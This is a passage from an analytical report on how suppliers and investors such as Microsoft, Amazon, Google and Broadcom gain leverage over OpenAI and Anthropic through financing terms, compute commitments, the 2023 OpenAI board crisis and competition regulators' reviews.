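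Amazon's money no longer gives OpenAI a reason to hurry its listing or announce AGI. Before April, though, the $35 billion Amazon had not yet paid probably gave OpenAI a strong reason to get Microsoft's exclusivity removed. OpenAI wanted that anyway, so Amazon's money may have sped up a change that was already coming.

Amazon could give up conditions it had negotiated because it had most of what it wanted once OpenAI was free to buy from AWS. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the investment as a way to trade capital for demand for Amazon's cloud and chips. Amazon also got about 5% of OpenAI, in preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public.

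Nvidia's plans for OpenAI changed even more. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, so OpenAI would have received the money only by using more of Nvidia's chips. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Letters of intent don't usually bind either side, and in February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion instead. Reuters did not describe the instalments of this smaller investment as depending on chip purchases.

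Nvidia's main leverage probably comes from its control over the supply of its chips. When they are scarce, a developer that has to wait longer for them falls behind, however much money it has. OpenAI reduced this risk in October 2025 by agreeing to use up to six gigawatts of chips from AMD, a rival designer. As part of the deal, AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages as OpenAI installs the chips.

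### What Anthropic signed with its suppliers

Anthropic keeps much less secret because it had to file its main contracts before it listed. Rijo found in them that Google's later payments can depend on revenue targets and Amazon's can depend on computing capacity. Anthropic still blacked out the revenue targets, the units of capacity, the price of each group of chips and several of the prices at which loans turn into shares.

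Amazon has some control over a capacity target, unlike a revenue target. If the contract counts chips that Amazon delivers, Amazon could postpone its own payments by delivering late. If it counts capacity that Anthropic orders, Anthropic has to buy more from Amazon to get Amazon's money. The public version of the contract doesn't show which applies.

Nolan reports that in April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services within a decade. By the end of July, Amazon had $15 billion left to provide. According to Amazon's filing, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, as it normally would, Anthropic has until May 2029 to qualify for the money.

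Amazon also has notes that it can convert into Anthropic stock, but only while its stake is no more than 12%. This contractual limit restricts conversions but doesn't force Amazon to sell shares it already owns. Amazon could have waived the limit for the listing but chose not to, according to Lichtenberg. Converting all the notes would have raised its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Amazon seems content to be a large creditor for now, perhaps because a bigger shareholding would attract scrutiny from competition regulators.

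Broadcom, which makes AI chips and networking equipment, offers the most unusual loan. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes it a fee every quarter. The loan works as follows:

1. Instead of paying the fee in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. It can do this for up to $42 billion of fees.
2. The note carries interest of 9% a year. If Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", the rate is 13%.
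3. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it falls due. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, so Anthropic then owes interest on the interest.

Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% interest and $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic never receives cash from these notes, so it can't spend the loan on another company's chips. Anthropic acknowledged in its listing papers that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic, lends it money and is now a shareholder, and these roles may conflict. As a lender, it would want Anthropic to be careful with money, even though it would also want Anthropic to lease more chips.

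Banks and investment firms are also involved in supplying computing power. In October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a new company, created only for this deal, that will borrow $63 billion to buy Broadcom's products and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Some of the lenders have a first lien, meaning the first claim on the new company's assets if it can't repay them. They could presumably take the chips, but that wouldn't entitle them to any model that had been running on the chips.

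AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Forkast reports that the chip order totals two gigawatts.

At the listing, seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares in a private sale at the public price of $83. Google bought about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves roughly $12.5 billion for Nvidia, Microsoft, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

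The seven companies' combined $26 billion bought about 2.4% of Anthropic. A stake that size would have given them very little say even with voting rights, and they have more influence through their supply and financing contracts.

| Supplier | Money offered to Anthropic | What the money depends on | What Anthropic must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $40 billion from April 2026, of which $10 billion remains | Revenue targets | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
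| Amazon | Up to $25 billion from April 2026, of which $15 billion remained in July | Computing capacity | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | Can only pay Broadcom's own leasing fees | Quarterly leasing fees |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion, of which $2.5 billion remains | Delivery and installation of AMD's chips | Not known |

These filings still give an incomplete picture. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners filed in 2026. Of 18 relationships in which another company supplied Anthropic, invested in it or hosted its computers, only four were ones in which both sides named each other. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. The two sides' figures also don't always match. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes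 differed by $15.7 billion.

### How Google's purchase reduced what it still owed

Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing was money it had already promised, paid early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported beforehand that Google had an option to buy the shares and that using it would reduce what Google had to provide under its separate financing agreement. The sums run as follows:

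1. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion and paid $10 billion at once. The other $30 billion was conditional.
2. Just before the listing, $20 billion was still available, so Google had apparently paid another $10 billion in between.
3. Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing, and the amount still available fell to $10 billion.

Google has therefore paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion. The total Anthropic could receive from Google didn't grow, but $10 billion of it no longer depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, so Google can no longer withhold that part.

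AMD's purchase worked the same way. The $2.5 billion it paid counts towards its $5 billion commitment, so Anthropic won't get more from AMD until it has passed enough milestones to earn the first $2.5 billion. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of the $26 billion, so only about $13.5 billion was new.

These purchases reduced both suppliers' financial leverage. In April, Google's conditional $30 billion was a very large sum for Anthropic. In November, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale, more than ten times Google's remaining $10 billion. Anthropic could now miss a revenue target without running short of money, at least for a year or two.

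### About $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers constrain it more than the conditions attached to suppliers' money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its commitments came to $895.4 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, $68 billion a year, meeting those commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about 13 years.

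Anthropic doesn't have to pay the full amount at once. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic had to pay the rest by April 2036, when its commitment to Amazon ends, the bill would average about $97 billion a year. Anthropic would need over 40% more revenue than it has now just to cover its computing costs.

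Anthropic's recent growth makes this less alarming. It earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. But it has to keep growing, because it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it trains fewer models or serves fewer customers.

If Anthropic held back a new model for six months over safety concerns and lost a fifth of its sales, it would forgo about $6.8 billion and still owe suppliers about $35 billion over the same period. It might also miss one of Google's targets, and it might get fewer chips later. Anthropic is due to gain access to about 3.5 gigawatts of computing power through Broadcom from 2027, and Particle News reports that Broadcom made the extra capacity depend on Anthropic's "continued commercial performance".

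In this example, the cost of delaying the model's release comes from the terms that Google and Broadcom signed, which reward growth. Most suppliers would sign similar terms. No supplier asks Anthropic to release the model, and Google and Broadcom may not know it exists.

Anthropic could afford this delay because of the $117 billion, but an indefinite halt to its most capable models would be harder to sustain. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would have to renegotiate its commitments or eventually default on some of them, and its suppliers would then help decide the company's future along with its board. Directors who wanted to be able to stop for years would have to keep a much larger reserve or sign smaller contracts.

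Smaller or shorter contracts also have drawbacks. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Long commitments are cheaper, and without them Anthropic might not get the chips at all.

### Do competing suppliers weaken each other?

Anthropic can reasonably reply that no single supplier controls it, because it has several. In May 2026 Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon, another five with Google and Broadcom, and capacity in two data centres owned by SpaceX. If Amazon threatened to withhold chips over a dispute about a model, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google, which would want the business.

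A lab's ability to turn to other suppliers of computing power is a strong reason to doubt that one investor could dictate terms. OpenAI, for example, obtained looser terms from Microsoft each time it had an alternative, first Stargate in January 2025 and then Amazon in 2026.

Using several suppliers does less to protect Anthropic against a sudden interruption. Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips need different software, and spare capacity on the scale Anthropic needs is hard to find at short notice. AWS is still Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. Google and Broadcom aren't fully independent suppliers either, because Broadcom supplies Google's chips, known as TPUs. An engineering fault or a shortage affecting TPUs could reduce what Anthropic gets from both.

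A supplier can also have leverage over Anthropic without any reported stake in it, as SpaceX does. SpaceX owns Anthropic's rival xAI and leases computing power to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Forkast. If SpaceX stopped delivering, Anthropic would have to replace capacity that costs it about $15 billion a year.

Suppliers may also have to choose between customers. Anthropic has warned that its cloud providers may put other customers first, including "competitors in which they have invested", and Amazon now has $50 billion invested in OpenAI. If Amazon has too few chips for both developers in 2028, one of them will get its capacity late.

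Competition among suppliers doesn't reduce the pressure on Anthropic to grow. Amazon, Google and Broadcom compete for its business, but all of them earn more when Anthropic trains larger models and serves more customers, so they can all push it to grow without coordinating.

Having several suppliers also affects who could stop an AGI system. When OpenAI ran only on Azure, Microsoft could in principle have halted any OpenAI model by switching off the machines. No single cloud company could now be sure of doing that to OpenAI or Anthropic. This limits investors' ability to interfere, but it also removes an outside safeguard that might have helped if a developer's own board failed to act.

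The other reply is that suppliers depend on their customers. OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. As Microsoft built capacity for such customers, the total cost of the servers, network equipment and software it owns rose from $133 billion to $216 billion in a year. If OpenAI left, Microsoft would have to find other users for many of its machines.

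Broadcom could lose money too, because it has promised to support the resale value of the chips in the $63 billion deal, up to the amount that the first-lien lenders provide. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for little, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. Amazon has even more to lose, because its Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the listing price. Cutting off Anthropic's chips would hurt one of Amazon's most valuable investments.

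Mutual dependence makes an open threat unlikely in an ordinary dispute, but OpenAI has more at risk than Microsoft. Microsoft made a net profit of about $134 billion in the year to June 2026 and would survive without OpenAI, while OpenAI might not survive a sudden loss of Azure. Mutual dependence also gives suppliers no reason to oppose a release that both sides expect to make money. It protects a developer much less from demands to sell more, sooner, than from demands that would damage its business.

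### Rights that suppliers have used

Zinner warns that a supplier's contractual right is not evidence that the supplier has used it to pressure Anthropic. The public record supports his warning about Anthropic, but it shows some use of exclusivity in OpenAI's case.

| Right | Holder | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply of computing power to OpenAI | Microsoft, until January 2025 | OpenAI obtained Microsoft's approval to build elsewhere |
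| Exclusive cloud for certain OpenAI products | Microsoft, until April 2026 | Microsoft reportedly considered suing, and the companies renegotiated |
| Conditions on $35 billion for OpenAI | Amazon | Amazon reportedly waited for the Microsoft dispute to end, then paid with the conditions unmet |
| Revenue targets for Anthropic | Google | None known; Google paid $10 billion early |
| Higher interest during a Breach Period | Broadcom | None known |

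In the known cases, suppliers used their leverage to decide where OpenAI would buy computing power and where it would sell its models. None of the cases shows a supplier demanding that a developer release a model, withhold one or change its safety tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a demand would probably be made privately, and neither side would have much reason to disclose it.

A right can also influence a developer without anyone using it. Anthropic's managers know about Google's revenue targets when they plan a launch, and may avoid decisions that would make the targets harder to meet. An outsider who saw the launch go ahead couldn't tell whether the contract had affected it.

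A lawsuit by ChatGPT users may produce better evidence about Microsoft. The users accuse Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the rest of the case goes ahead, the users' lawyers can ask for Microsoft's internal messages about how much capacity it gave OpenAI, and why.

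## How investors influence developers without votes

The best-documented case of investor pressure on a frontier developer took place over five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the decision. Britain's competition regulator later read both companies' internal documents about that week, and several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

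### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. The board chose its own members and controlled the for-profit company. A majority of directors could therefore replace the chief executive, and no investor could overrule or remove the directors.

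The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a voting director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Reid Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards, left OpenAI's in March 2023. If Microsoft had filled its seat and Hoffman had stayed, with no other changes, the board would have had eight directors, and the four who removed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority.

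In October 2025, Sutskever explained under oath why he had wanted Altman removed. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered the removal for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

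The crisis then unfolded quickly:

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.
- Saturday 18 November: Executives and investors began pressing for Altman's return. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI.
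- Sunday 19 November: The board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Just before midnight, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab.
- Monday 20 November: A large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.
- Tuesday 21 November: Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that Toner and McCauley would leave the board.

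OpenAI's merger talks with Anthropic were extremely brief. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles, but he did not know what they were. One may have been the companies' contracts with investors, since OpenAI had promised Microsoft cloud exclusivity and Anthropic had recently taken money from Amazon and Google.

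Legally, the board could have held out. OpenAI's agreements with investors put the mission ahead of profit, and the directors did not owe Microsoft a return. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and said that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, by his account, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think OpenAI was in them.

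He eventually supported Altman's return. Musk's lawyer asked why the board as a whole had given way, but the released part of the transcript ends before the answer.

### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

Microsoft's main contribution was a job offer to every OpenAI employee. The staff could have threatened to resign without it, but the offer made their threat much more believable. Microsoft had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of the same work there.

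Microsoft's offer to hire everyone also weakened the board's position. If the staff had scattered to many companies, directors who thought OpenAI had become dangerous could at least have slowed its research by holding out. After the offer, holding out would probably have moved that research to a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

Microsoft prepared for this outcome almost immediately. Satya Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, The American Bazaar reported. The plan was partly defensive. Nadella worried that employees would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News, and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also said Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" when it gave up scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used.

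Nadella was careful to keep open the option of working with OpenAI. In a message posted on 19 November and included in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. Microsoft would have a stable partner again if the board reinstated Altman, and would otherwise have Altman, many of his colleagues and its existing licence. Either result was better for Microsoft than an OpenAI run by directors who had surprised it.

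The CMA's account of Microsoft's role is the most useful because the regulator could compare what the companies told it with what their executives had written at the time. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had almost no direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior OpenAI staff. OpenAI employees and executives, not Microsoft, organised the letter. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

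Employees had money at stake too. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion when Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An engineer who expected to sell $2 million of shares had a strong reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity, but he may not have been typical. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

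Thrive could not vote against the directors, but it had leverage through the staff because its offer gave hundreds of employees a reason to want the crisis over. Other investors were more confrontational, and Reuters reported at the time that some were considering suing the board. They would have had a weak case, given the warnings in the agreements they had signed.

| Group | What it could do | What it did |
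|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff | Leave, and take most of the company's expertise with them | Threatened to resign |
| OpenAI's executives | Persuade staff and negotiate with the board | Helped organise the letter and warned that the company would be destroyed |
| Microsoft | Employ the staff and let them continue similar work | Hired Altman, then offered jobs to everyone |
| Other investors | Buy employees' shares, or refuse to | Pressed for Altman's return; some reportedly considered suing |

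### Choosing the next board

Microsoft also wanted a say in who would supervise OpenAI after the crisis. In *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, Jones (2023) quoted Nadella as saying during the crisis, "Surprises are bad." Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance but left it unclear whether Microsoft would ask for its own directors.

Microsoft had a say in who joined OpenAI's board, even without a vote, because Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked its leaders what they thought of possible directors. A court exhibit described in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* shows that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave that answer, "strong, strong no," about Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because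 of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Nadella's own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions, and the CMA agrees that Microsoft's role in choosing directors was not decisive. Still, Altman consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, while negotiating over who would supervise him. An investor in that position may not need a formal veto, because a chief executive who wants its support has a reason to drop any candidate it dislikes.

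According to *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023), the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors, though Microsoft became an observer for a few months. A week earlier, Meyer (2023) had called the result "pretty ideal for Microsoft" in a headline. That seems right, because Altman was back and Microsoft had not had to absorb hundreds of new employees or explain to regulators why it had hired away its partner's staff.

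### Why the crisis is thin evidence

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, executives and investors all wanted the same thing, so the episode doesn't show whether Microsoft could have won a dispute with OpenAI's board alone. A far better test would be a dispute in which Microsoft wanted a model released and most of OpenAI's researchers thought it was dangerous. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff would give it little leverage if few of them wanted to accept.

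The dispute also wasn't about a model. Sutskever complained about Altman's honesty and management, and the CMA found that the board's decision had nothing to do with Microsoft. Staff who would not follow directors in a dispute over Altman's character might still support them if they halted a launch and published alarming test results.

These directors were also unusually badly prepared. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Much of his memo relied on what one executive, Mira Murati, had told him, and he did not check her account with the other people it named. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about their reasons. In an email written two days after the dismissal and published by Internal Tech Emails, Scott explained to Nadella and others why he thought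 the board had acted. A board with a clear explanation and a successor staff respected might have lasted longer than five days.

The crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive can be of very little use if employees can leave together and an investor is ready to hire them. We can't infer from it how often investors would prevail.

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft now than it did in 2023. But Microsoft is much further along with its own models, so researchers who left OpenAI for Microsoft would join a stronger AI laboratory than they would have then.

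### When does influence become control?

Microsoft's part in Altman's return led the CMA to consider whether it had gained control of OpenAI. UK merger law has three levels of control over a company's "policy", which means its strategy and behaviour in the market:

- Material influence is the ability to affect that policy, for example by blocking a proposal.
- De facto control is the ability to determine the policy in practice, without a controlling legal interest.
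- Full legal control is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes.

A cloud company that can block a developer's deal with Google has material influence. If it could also decide which deals the developer makes, it would be much closer to de facto control. The CMA looks at commercial reality as well as legal rights, and there is no exact point at which strong influence becomes control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches one of these levels of influence or control, or moves up to a higher one.

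In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. This admission carried little risk, because the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal takes place or becomes public. Since Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control, the CMA had no new merger to review.

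OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, which the published decision redacts, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over its restructuring and its supply of computing power, so it may have hoped that a regulator's attention would help, but the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

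The regulator found evidence of pressure through money, computing power and intellectual property. Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Its hold on computing power had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

The CMA's most detailed published example is from early 2023, when OpenAI told Microsoft about a possible collaboration with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product with OpenAI's ordinary API instead. The CMA included this as evidence of Microsoft's influence, but the published text doesn't establish that Microsoft stopped the collaboration.

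Plenty of evidence also suggested that OpenAI acted independently of Microsoft. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise and offered it to the business customers Microsoft wanted. It found new investors, made a deal with Apple and added ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive. On the four decisions about AGI, Microsoft had influence over how OpenAI released its models and to whom, but the CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

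In its decision, the CMA gave particular weight to the companies' loosening of Microsoft's cloud exclusivity in January 2025. It did not rule on what it would have decided in November 2023, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing power.

Some critics thought politics had affected the result. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a campaign group, who said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The decision came one day after the inquiry formally launched, but the CMA had already spent more than a year gathering evidence. It had first asked for comments in December 2023, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The one-day gap doesn't settle whether the government's enthusiasm for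 economic growth influenced the outcome.

A bigger problem is that the law applies to changes in control. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's first investment, because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. By the time OpenAI was important enough to investigate, the CMA could no longer challenge the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. An investor who invests early enough can therefore keep strong influence over a developer as it approaches AGI, as long as that influence never becomes outright control.

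### Other decisions in Britain and Europe

The CMA looked at three other partnerships that bear on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and each turned on a different question.

| Partnership | Date | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared | Microsoft gained a team and its know-how, but the CMA expected no substantial loss of competition |
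| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside the CMA's powers | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside the CMA's powers | Microsoft had material influence, but it had not increased to control |

In its Amazon decision, the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic was too small in Britain for the merger rules to apply. The CMA decided that question only in the Google case, where it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

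The size of an investment is a poor guide to whether a regulator can act. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, but found no merger when Microsoft spent billions of dollars on OpenAI and helped to restore its chief executive. The decisions are consistent because Microsoft had taken over Inflection's team and its work, while OpenAI remained a separate business with its own management.

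The CMA's Anthropic decisions are also badly out of date. Press reports at the time of the FTC's study put Google's investment at $2.55 billion, and by November 2026 Google had invested about thirteen times as much. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that its British sales are very unlikely to still fall below the CMA's threshold for review. The CMA would now be judging very different relationships, though it might well reach the same conclusion about influence, because Anthropic has several suppliers and neither investor has votes.

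EU merger rules apply to an investment only if it gives the investor "decisive influence", which is a harder test to meet than material influence. The European Commission began looking at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024, according to the FTC. That June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the rules did not cover the deal because Microsoft had not gained lasting control. Her officials went on to ask about the exclusivity terms, which competition law can prohibit even without a merger.

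### Advice, information and exclusivity

The FTC staff's January 2025 report is more useful than the merger decisions for seeing how an investor can influence a developer day to day. The FTC was not deciding whether to block a deal, and the report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, in addition to rights to advise the developer. Advance notice gives an investor time to object before a decision becomes public and hard to reverse. If Nadella had known about Altman's dismissal a week earlier, he could have tried to change the directors' minds in private.

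Investors also received information that developers would normally keep from a supplier or a competitor. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. In at least one partnership, the contract required the developer to share financial and performance information, which one company described as "very sensitive". Another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI developers would need from data centres years ahead.

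Such information strengthens an investor's bargaining position. A developer with six months of cash left might hope to persuade a new investor that it can afford to wait, but it can't bluff an existing investor who sees its sales every week.

The investor may also learn how to compete with the developer. In some partnerships, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could see its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. This knowledge makes the investor less dependent on the developer, so it can more easily leave the partnership if the two disagree.

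The FTC found that several partnerships limited what the developer could offer to other cloud companies. One cloud company sought equal access to new models and parity in pricing, marketing and sales commissions. These terms don't let the investor choose what the developer builds, but they do mean the developer has to consider its partner in almost every commercial decision, even when the partner takes no part in it.

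The companies also disagreed about where the relationships might lead. In their documents, some treated a full takeover of the developer as a possibility, while others were less receptive to the idea.

Two of the agency's commissioners supported only part of the report. Andrew Ferguson, who became chair later that month, published a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined. In it, he stressed AI's promise for innovation and economic growth. The study led to no order against any partnership, and agency staff said that a proper analysis of the partnerships' effect on competition would need much more evidence.

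### Dario Amodei on future money

All these forms of influence depend on an existing contract or relationship, but Dario Amodei has described one that does not. On 20 July 2025, he told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. The message leaked within days.

Amodei argued for taking Gulf state investment because it would be much harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier without it. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025). He acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators, but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

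Anthropic had opposed large AI data centres in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use their control over the supply of AI to gain military power or leverage over democracies. Its CEO argued that investment from Gulf states would not give them that control if it was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", as *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes him.

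He also identified a weakness in his plan. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* quotes him as saying that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could give investors "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". For example, a Gulf fund could buy shares with no votes, board seat or supply contract. If it later asked Anthropic to support a data centre in its country, Anthropic would not be obliged to agree, but would know that it might lose the fund's next investment by refusing.

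A rough calculation shows how large this pressure could be. Suppose the fund has hinted that it will invest $10 billion next year, and a refusal would reduce the chance of this from 80% to 50%. The refusal would have an expected cost of $3 billion in funding, even though nobody has made a threat. If other investors would provide the $10 billion on the same terms, the cost would fall to almost zero. An investor's leverage therefore depends more on how hard it would be to replace than on how much it already owns.

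Amodei's argument is persuasive partly because he wanted staff to accept the investment, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its risks. But he was warning that an investor might make such a demand, not reporting that one had. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September, and there is no public evidence that it has asked for anything beyond a return.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon and Google, and to every large investor in OpenAI. It may apply less to Anthropic now that it is listed on the stock market. A listed company can sell shares to thousands of unconnected buyers, none of whom can credibly promise or withhold the next $10 billion. But Anthropic has committed to spending so much with its suppliers that it may need very large investors again.

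### Investors who talk to the government

Investors can also take their concerns to people who have power over the developer. Two episodes from 2026 suggest that Anthropic's investors have done so, though little is known about either.

Early in the year, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some of Anthropic's investors contacted the Trump administration to try to calm the dispute, according to a Reuters report that The Information cites. They may have been helping Anthropic hold its position or looking for a compromise it didn't want. Either way, investors with no authority to speak for the company were trying to influence how its models could be used.

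In the other episode, in June 2026, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models three days after releasing them, following a government order. The Information reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted. This doesn't show that he caused the order, and an official said the order was specific to how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns.

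Jassy's motives are hard to judge. Amazon sells Claude and owns a large part of Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the models were withdrawn, which suggests that his concern was genuine. But Amazon was also a large investor in OpenAI. If officials did act partly on what he said, an investor that can't vote for Anthropic's directors helped halt a release that Anthropic's board had allowed.

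## Does limiting investors' power protect a developer's public purpose?

If Andy Jassy's reported warning about an Anthropic model in June 2026 came from a real worry about safety, one of Anthropic's largest investors was more cautious than its board. The argument for limiting investors' power assumes the reverse. It runs as follows:

1. AGI may impose large costs on people who own no shares in the company that builds it.
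2. Investors gain from faster releases and higher sales.
3. Investors who controlled a developer would use that control to get those gains.
4. So people with no financial stake should control the developer.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, use "guardians" for people who can override investors and choose their own successors. They point out that concluding that limits on investors' power protect a developer's public purpose requires assuming that guardians will represent society well even though society can't remove them.

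### Costs that fall on people without shares

Many companies harm outsiders, and the usual remedies are lawsuits and regulation. A car maker that has to compensate everyone its cars injure has a financial reason to build safer cars, whoever controls the company.

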